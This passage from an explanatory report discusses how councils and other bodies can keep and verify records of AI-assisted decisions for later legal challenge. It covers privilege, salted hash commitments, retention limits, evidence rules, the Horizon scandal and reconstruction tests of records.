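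These rulings conflict less than the results suggest. Warner was representing herself, while Heppner had lawyers and acted without their direction. Sharing a document with an outsider is also much more likely to waive attorney-client privilege than work-product protection. The courts do differ on whose work the work-product doctrine protects. Rakoff read it as protecting lawyers' thinking, whereas the civil rule applied in Warner's case covers documents prepared by a "party or its representative".

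Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) groups a third case, *Morgan v. V2X*, with *Warner*. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the litigant's prompts and outputs were not directly at issue in *Morgan*.

Neither ruling would help a licensing office hide the prompts behind a decision, because the officer wrote them to decide an application. A prompt sent after the refusal is harder to classify. If the scrapyard officer then asked the model whether the noise ground was strong enough, the council might call that preparation for an appeal. That argument might succeed under *Warner*, but a judge who followed *Heppner* would ask whether the council's solicitor had requested the work. The council should keep its lawyers' AI sessions separate from its licensing officers', so that an argument about privilege doesn't delay disclosure of the rest of the record.

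Trade secrets rarely justify withholding everything, because a court can order the other side's lawyer and expert to keep the documents they read confidential. Such an order can also restrict their use of AI. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports a ruling of 2 December against Alan Tillman, who is defending himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb. He had given an AI agent access to Airbnb's confidential files without first certifying the safeguards that the court's order required. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his drive, but the judge still found a violation. A lawyer with 4,000 pages of logs to read will want an AI's help, so the parties should agree beforehand on which tools are acceptable.

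### Fixing the content now and revealing it later

The scrapyard file includes letters from neighbours, and the council may have to black out their names and addresses. The owner's lawyer can't tell what the hidden text says, or whether the council changed it after the appeal arrived. The council can address the second concern by publishing a *commitment*, a value that fixes the content of a field without revealing it.

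A plain hash doesn't work as a commitment for short answers. Suppose the council publishes the hash of a field that can contain only "yes" or "no", depending on whether the officer read the noise appendix. The lawyer can hash both words and see which result matches. The same method reveals a risk score between 0 and 100 in at most 101 attempts. A date of birth in the past century takes at most about 36,500, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Long documents are also at risk if the reader can guess most of the text, as with a standard letter in which only the name changes.

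The remedy is a *salt*, a long random number that the council adds before hashing:

> published value = hash(salt, "officer read noise appendix", "no")

A salt of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for the lawyer to try. On 14 May the council sends the published value to an outside body. In February it gives the lawyer the salt and the answer. The lawyer's expert hashes them again and compares the result with the outside body's copy. The council can't claim that the answer was "yes", because it has no practical way to find a salt that gives the same hash when combined with "yes".

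Each field needs its own salt. If all the fields shared one, the council would reveal it with the first answer, and anyone who saw it could then guess the other short answers. The hash should also include the field's name, or the council could present a "no" from one field as the answer to another.

The council can then combine the salted hashes of the record's twelve fields in a Merkle tree and lodge only the root. To reveal one field, it supplies the salt, the answer and at most four other hashes. SD-JWT, an internet standard for digital credentials, also uses salted hashes to hide and reveal fields. It lets the issuer add decoy hashes to conceal how many fields exist, but a council should not use them, because the owner needs to know how much the council is holding back.

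The council should give the owner the names of all twelve fields, so that the lawyer can ask a judge to open the withheld ones privately. A reviewer should treat a lost salt as seriously as a lost document, since the council could hide an awkward answer by claiming to have lost its salt. Salting does make honest deletion easier, because the council can destroy the contents and the salts when the retention period ends. The remaining hashes will reveal practically nothing, and the log will still pass its tampering check.

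### How long to keep it

Data protection law forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it, so the council has to know how late a challenge can arrive. Some common limits are:

| Challenge | Usual time limit |
|---|---|
| Annulling an arbitral award in England | 28 days |
| Annulling an award under the UNCITRAL Model Law | Three months |
| Judicial review in England | Promptly, and within three months |
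| Enforcing a New York Convention award in the United States | Three years |
| Suing a US federal agency under the general statute | Six years from the harm to the claimant |
| Suing for breach of contract in England | Six years |

These limits apply only to starting a case, and courts can extend some of them. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is therefore too short for half the entries in the table, and an arbitrator may need to keep drafts for years after the deadline for seeking annulment has passed.

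Once a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, American courts expect it to stop deleting relevant material. English lawyers must tell their clients to preserve documents as soon as litigation is in prospect. A letter threatening the council with an appeal would clearly meet either test. The council should also tell its AI supplier to stop deleting relevant material, because the supplier's system may delete conversations automatically after 30 days.

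Courts have long presumed that withheld evidence would hurt the party withholding it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

Under Rule 37(e), the modern American rule for lost electronic records, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of it. If the party was careless, the judge can only repair the harm, for example by letting the jury hear evidence about the loss. A challenger who wants the jury to be told to presume this should therefore ask who controlled the automatic deletion and when they learned of the dispute.

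A duty to preserve evidence can also cover the records of people who have nothing to do with a case. In May 2025, in the copyright litigation that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted. Some business customers, such as those on ChatGPT Enterprise, were exempt. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might delete the evidence. OpenAI replied that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users worldwide. The duty to save new conversations ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep those it had already saved.

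The publishers also sought a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 a district judge upheld an order to produce it. Rakoff cites this ruling for the view that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations they voluntarily share with an AI service. Conversations can also become public. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026) reports that a California judge ordered the release of a mass killer's chat logs, which OpenAI had fought to keep secret.

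The publishers' fear was reasonable, but the order was very broad for a dispute about copied articles. An organisation can reduce the risk of such a broad order by filing each AI conversation under the decision it belongs to. The council could then preserve everything about the scrapyard without suspending the deletion of every other applicant's records. The council should not promise applicants that its supplier will always delete their data on schedule, because a court may order the supplier to keep it.

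### The temptation to log less

A cautious lawyer might conclude from these cases that the council should keep as few records as possible. Nobody can make the council hand over a prompt that no longer exists, and routine deletion is often lawful until a dispute is foreseeable. Such a lawyer would not want the scrapyard officer's note about the unread noise appendix kept on file.

But the council can't delete every copy. The supplier may still have the conversation, and an employee may have taken a screenshot. If the damaging draft turns up, the council will need its own record to show that the officer corrected the draft. The arbitrator in the Quebec case similarly had an innocent explanation but no dated draft to support it. The case for logging less is therefore strong for keystrokes and spelling queries but weak for outputs that an official relied on.

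Lawmakers could weaken an organisation's incentive to omit particular records by requiring them. They could also limit how others use the most candid material. American hospitals can report errors to specialised safety organisations under a 2005 law that generally keeps those reports out of court, while the patient's medical record remains available. A similar rule could protect a council's internal study of how often officers skip appendices, but it should not protect the note that the officer in this case skipped an appendix, because the owner needs that note to challenge the refusal.

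### Getting an American court to accept the record

In an American federal trial, the party that offers a record must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. The threshold is low, because the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the record genuine. Three rules cover most computer records:

- **Rule 901(b)(9)** lets a party describe the system that made the record and show that it produces accurate results.
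- **Rule 902(13)** lets a qualified person certify this in writing, so that nobody has to testify about it.
- **Rule 902(14)** does the same for copied data, usually through a certificate that the hashes of the copy and the original match.

Rule 902(14) would help the council prove that its exported log was a faithful copy, but not that the original log was true. A certificate under Rule 902(13) has a similar limit, since software can accurately record a summary that misstates the noise survey. The officer's own notes raise the separate problem of hearsay. Courts usually admit notes made routinely at the time, but are much more wary of notes written for the lawsuit.

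Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close a loophole for AI output. An expert witness who relies on an AI system must show that the method is reliable, but a party might avoid that test by having someone other than an expert, such as the employee who ran the system, present the result. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing the rule for comment. The original draft, which Law360 quotes, would have admitted "machine-generated evidence" without an expert only if the party showed, as for expert testimony, that the evidence would help the jury, was based on enough data, and came from reliable methods applied reliably to the case.

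The rule would have covered only some uses of a decision record. If an American council offered its model's summary to prove how noisy a scrapyard was, the judge would probably have had to test the model's reliability. The rule would probably not have applied if the council offered the summary to show what the officer had read, because the summary's accuracy would not matter for that purpose.

The proposal drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Many objected to its breadth, and the legal foundation WLF (2026) complained that the rule, taken literally, would count a computer printout as machine-generated evidence. Some critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's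 *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.

On 7 May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held the rule back for further study. It wanted technical specialists to examine a revised draft before it decided whether any rule was necessary. The draft, published in the committee's report of 17 May (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice and ordinarily requires an expert. Under its explanatory note, judges would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If the final rule keeps that note, good logs will help a party get AI evidence admitted.

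Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

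The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), on AI fabrications such as deepfakes, but is holding it in reserve. Under the rule, a party who alleged that AI had fabricated a record would have to produce evidence of this before the other side had to prove that the record was more likely than not genuine. This would protect honest parties from baseless accusations, but a challenger may need the other side's logs to find that evidence.

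### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office scandal is the strongest argument against that presumption.

From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Days before her trial, the Post Office's lawyers received a report about a bug that affected branch balances, but her defence did not get it. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

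In 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs could cause false shortfalls. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021, along with 38 others, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

English law was once stricter, because section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, partly because the requirement was burdensome and a certificate that the computer was working often revealed little about a complex system. Parliament repealed it, and from 2000 prosecutors could again rely on the older presumption that the computer had been working properly.

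The Law Commission had a point, because a court can't hold a hearing on the software behind every phone bill. But a defendant needs the list of known faults to rebut the presumption, and the prosecutor or its supplier usually has that list. Misra disputed the figures but couldn't show why they were wrong.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, has proposed that parties who rely on computer evidence disclose records such as known errors and audit reports at the start of a case. This would take less work than proving from scratch that every system works, and it would have given Misra's lawyers something to investigate. The proposal depends on the organisation keeping an honest list of faults, though an outside auditor could compare the list with customers' complaints.

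More than five years after the High Court's judgment, reform in England had reached only a call for evidence, which the Ministry of Justice ran from January to April 2025. The ministry asked how criminal courts should treat software-generated evidence, and proposed excluding routine material such as text messages and photographs from the scope.

Someone challenging an AI-assisted decision can face the same problem as Misra. If the scrapyard council relies on its log to show that the officer opened page 187, the owner's lawyer should ask for the logging software's known faults and the names of everyone who could change an entry. A matching hash would not have protected Misra, because Horizon could have recorded a false shortfall and then kept that record unchanged.

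## Testing whether a stranger can use the record

A council can use a reconstruction test to find out whether its records would satisfy a hostile lawyer before one asks for them. Unlike planted errors, which test the officer, this method tests the records. The council draws past decisions at random and gives each record to someone with no connection to the office or its software. That reader tries to answer four basic questions: who made the decision, what material they based it on, what the AI contributed, and whether the record is as it stood at the time.

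### Running the test

The reader gets what the other side's lawyer would get, and nobody from the council may explain an abbreviation or suggest a page. Within a fixed time, perhaps 90 minutes, the reader answers each question and cites the entry that supports the answer, or says that the record doesn't settle it. For the scrapyard refusal, the marking scheme might look like this:

| Question | Correct answer | Likely mistake with a thin record |
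|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The officer, who noted a provisional view before the model drafted any reasons | The officer, because of the signature |
| On what material? | Parts of the file and the model's summary; nobody read the noise appendix | The whole 240-page file |
| What did the AI contribute? | A summary and draft reasons, in which the officer corrected two mistakes | Only a summary |
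| Is this the original record? | Yes, it matches the hash that an outside body holds | Yes, the log has a time on it |

The first and last mistakes reach the right conclusion on bad evidence, so the marker should give them no credit.

The marker should also count "can't tell" separately from a wrong answer. A reader who can't tell will ask for more, while one who wrongly believes the officer read the whole file will stop looking. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports that an audit of AI-written research with a fixed budget could not verify 26 of one system's claims, but a wider search found support for 22 of them.

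The correct answers have to come from outside the record, or a reader could score full marks by relying on a false record. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI system that reviews scientific papers and logs its evidence. Two people checked 120 of its comments and found that the log supported 98.3% of them, but only 87.2% of the log entries the comments relied on were faithful to the paper under review. Someone who checked the comments against the log alone would have missed most of the errors.

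The council could take its answers from the AI supplier's copy, the document store and an interview with the officer. The interview should happen within days of the decision, so the council might sample five decisions a month and tell the officers only afterwards. The reader could see the record much later, as a judge would.

Someone must write the marking criteria in advance. Brandes graded 25 platform entries. Under the original criterion, seven fully explained how the rule applied, but only one did under a stricter reading adopted partway through.

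Readers also stop being strangers as they work through the records. By the tenth, they will know the council's jargon and where it keeps things, so twelve people checking five records each would be a better test than one person checking 60.

Software can't replace these readers. Brandes planted 164 defects in three invented records and ran a standard format check on the records. The check caught the 51 defects that removed a required section and none of the others, and it accepted a record in which every free-text answer was blank.

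### What 60 good records prove

Suppose readers answer all four questions correctly for 60 random records. The true failure rate could still be almost 5%, as with the auditor's sample of 60 summaries. If it were 5%, the chance of drawing 60 good records would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, just low enough to rule that rate out at 95% confidence. One failure among the 60 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 7.7%. To lower the limit to 1%, the council would need 299 records without a failure.

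The average can also hide poor records of the decisions people are most likely to challenge. If 5% of licensing decisions are refusals, a random sample of 60 will contain about three. Three good records are compatible with a failure rate among refusals of up to 63%, so the council should draw a separate sample of refusals.

All these figures depend on the council drawing its sample from a complete list of decisions. New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A sample drawn only from decisions made with reported tools would miss any made with unreported ones. The council should draw from every decision letter it sent, whether or not its software marked the decision as AI-assisted.

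### Altered records

In a second arm of the test, an outside body alters some records before the readers get them. It tells the readers that some records may be false, but not which or how many. The alterations should vary, because different evidence exposes each one:

| Alteration | What should expose it |
|---|---|
| Change one entry | The log's own hash check |
| Change one entry and rebuild the hash chain | The root that a witness holds |
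| Delete the last entry | The witness's root, or its count of entries |
| Replace the model's summary before the root goes out | The AI supplier's copy |
| Leave out a chat on the officer's phone | Probably nothing the reader has |

The last row is worth including even though every reader will probably miss it, because it reminds the council what its record can't prove.

Readers who rely on careful reading alone will probably miss most of these, as the human panels did when Dai and colleagues altered agent records. If one record in 100 were false, readers as accurate as those panels would flag about 27 genuine records for every false one they caught. The council should therefore count false alarms as well as catches, and credit a catch only if the reader can point to the mismatch. It should also note how many readers ran the hash check. If most didn't, improving the instructions should take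 priority over improving the cryptography.

### Mock inspections

Many drug manufacturers already prepare for hostile reviewers by hiring former inspectors or consultants to carry out mock inspections. The visitor picks a batch, asks for its records, times how long staff take to find them and questions the people who signed them. European manufacturing rules also require firms to inspect themselves and to test their recall arrangements regularly. In a mock recall, staff start from a batch number and try to trace every customer who received part of the batch. They can check the result because the quantities shipped, kept and destroyed should add up to the quantity made.

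A mock inspection is easier than a reconstruction test in that staff can explain the file. A council could run both in sequence. The reader would first answer from the record alone, then question the officer and answer again. Any improvement in the answers would show how much the council depends on the officer's memory, which an appeal judge usually can't consult.

A council may hesitate to create a document that lists its own failures. The FDA has long had a policy of not asking for a firm's internal audit reports during routine inspections, so that firms have less reason to avoid writing candid ones. A council has no such assurance, since someone could request its test results under freedom-of-information law.

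Mock inspections are an established practice, but firms seldom publish the results, so it is hard to say how well a good performance in one predicts the outcome of a real inspection.

### Two counts from the same 32 companies

In New York City, two sets of officials checked the same companies' published records and reached very different counts. Under the city's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year and must publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work in December 2025.

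City staff had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors criticised city staff for not using the department's own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

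The 17 are only potential problems, several may concern the same company, and neither side had an answer key, so the gap does not show that the city missed 16 violations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the city saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to investigate all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that conducts such bias audits. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the result of a review depends heavily on who reads the record and what instructions they have. A shared marking scheme would have shown where the two teams disagreed.

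The city took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits. This was also not a random sample, so neither count gives a failure rate for New York's employers.

The Comptroller's staff also tested whether an outsider could complain. They called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. A reconstruction test could start the same way, with the reader posing as an ordinary applicant and asking the council for the record.

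### Where outside readers get stuck

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues report that six of them spent hundreds of hours finding and extracting data from 116 New York bias audits. In 86% of the audits, they could not tell when the employer first used the tool, a date the law requires employers to disclose. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for. Some employers or auditors had posted a new audit at the old one's web address, which removed the old one.

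Missing data could also make a published result impossible to interpret. Suppose an audit reports that 40 of 100 women advanced, compared with 50% of men, and that the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. The ratio of the two rates is 0.8, the lowest that passes a common American rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. But if all 50 unknown applicants were women, the rate for women could be anywhere from 40/150 (27%) to 90/150 (60%), and the ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and when they instead assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

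These audits cover whole tools, so the percentages don't predict how readers would do with records of single decisions. But auditors elsewhere report similar trouble. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools. Interviewees said that organisations often left out, or only partly disclosed, details such as the model's version and the data's source. One government auditor said "90% of the work" was figuring out what the tables and columns meant. Another interviewee complained that organisations usually admit only auditors who are "willing to say nice things" about the technology. That is a good reason to let an outside body choose the readers for a reconstruction test.

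The same study catalogued 390 audit tools. Only two were for communicating an audit's results, and none was designed for managing or cleaning the data. The search ended in September 2023, so newer tools may have filled some of these gaps.

There is less direct evidence about judges. Alshehri identified the obstacles by analysing 53 documents, not by interviewing judges, which Alshehri considered impractical, partly because the research began during the COVID-19 pandemic. The thesis also notes that judges rarely assess in their judgments how well they can review opaque technology. If a judge misunderstood a log without realising it, the mistake wouldn't appear in such documents, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens or to determine which kind of record would prevent it.

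### The missing comparison

A limited search found no controlled study that gave outside reviewers different designs of decision record and scored their answers. Evaluations of most published logging systems measure speed and tamper detection, not whether a reviewer reached the right answer. Nakrani built AuditWeave for reviewers and found that it could retrieve a chain of 100,000 events behind a conclusion in about 110 milliseconds, but the evaluation didn't test whether a reviewer could understand them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) similarly reports tamper-evident records that add a few milliseconds per action. The six-question comparison in *Brain API* scores what each record contains, but an auditor might find less than that. The Home Office's check of 203 asylum summaries tested the summaries, not whether an outsider could reconstruct a decision.

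Some studies come closer to testing whether a stranger can use the record. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people compared an AI agent whose steps they could inspect with one that only summarised its changes. But they were steering the agent as it worked, so they already knew what they had asked it to do. *AUDITA* (2026) reports a test with known answers, in which AI judges read 184 saved logs from groups of AI agents and tried to name the agent responsible for a failure. They succeeded 41% to 51% of the time, depending on the method. The judges ran on an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and current models would probably do better.

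In the comparison of AI research systems, the audit could not verify 7.2% of claims from the system designed for auditing, compared with 42% to 59% for the others. The systems had also done different research, so differences in their records may not explain the whole gap. When people reviewed 20 selected verdicts from the audit, they changed six.

*AutoResearch* (2026) sets out a protocol that would suit decision records. Between 15 and 30 people who had no part in the project would look for faulty evidence in an AI agent's work, using the agent's ordinary output folder in one condition. The study would measure how long they took, what they missed and how confident they were. Participants would know that every task contains a fault, which the protocol acknowledges as a weakness.

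A trial of decision records doesn't need to be large. If readers answered correctly for 60% of thin records and 80% of full ones, a trial with about 80 independent readings of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 90 minutes each, those 160 readings would take about 240 hours.
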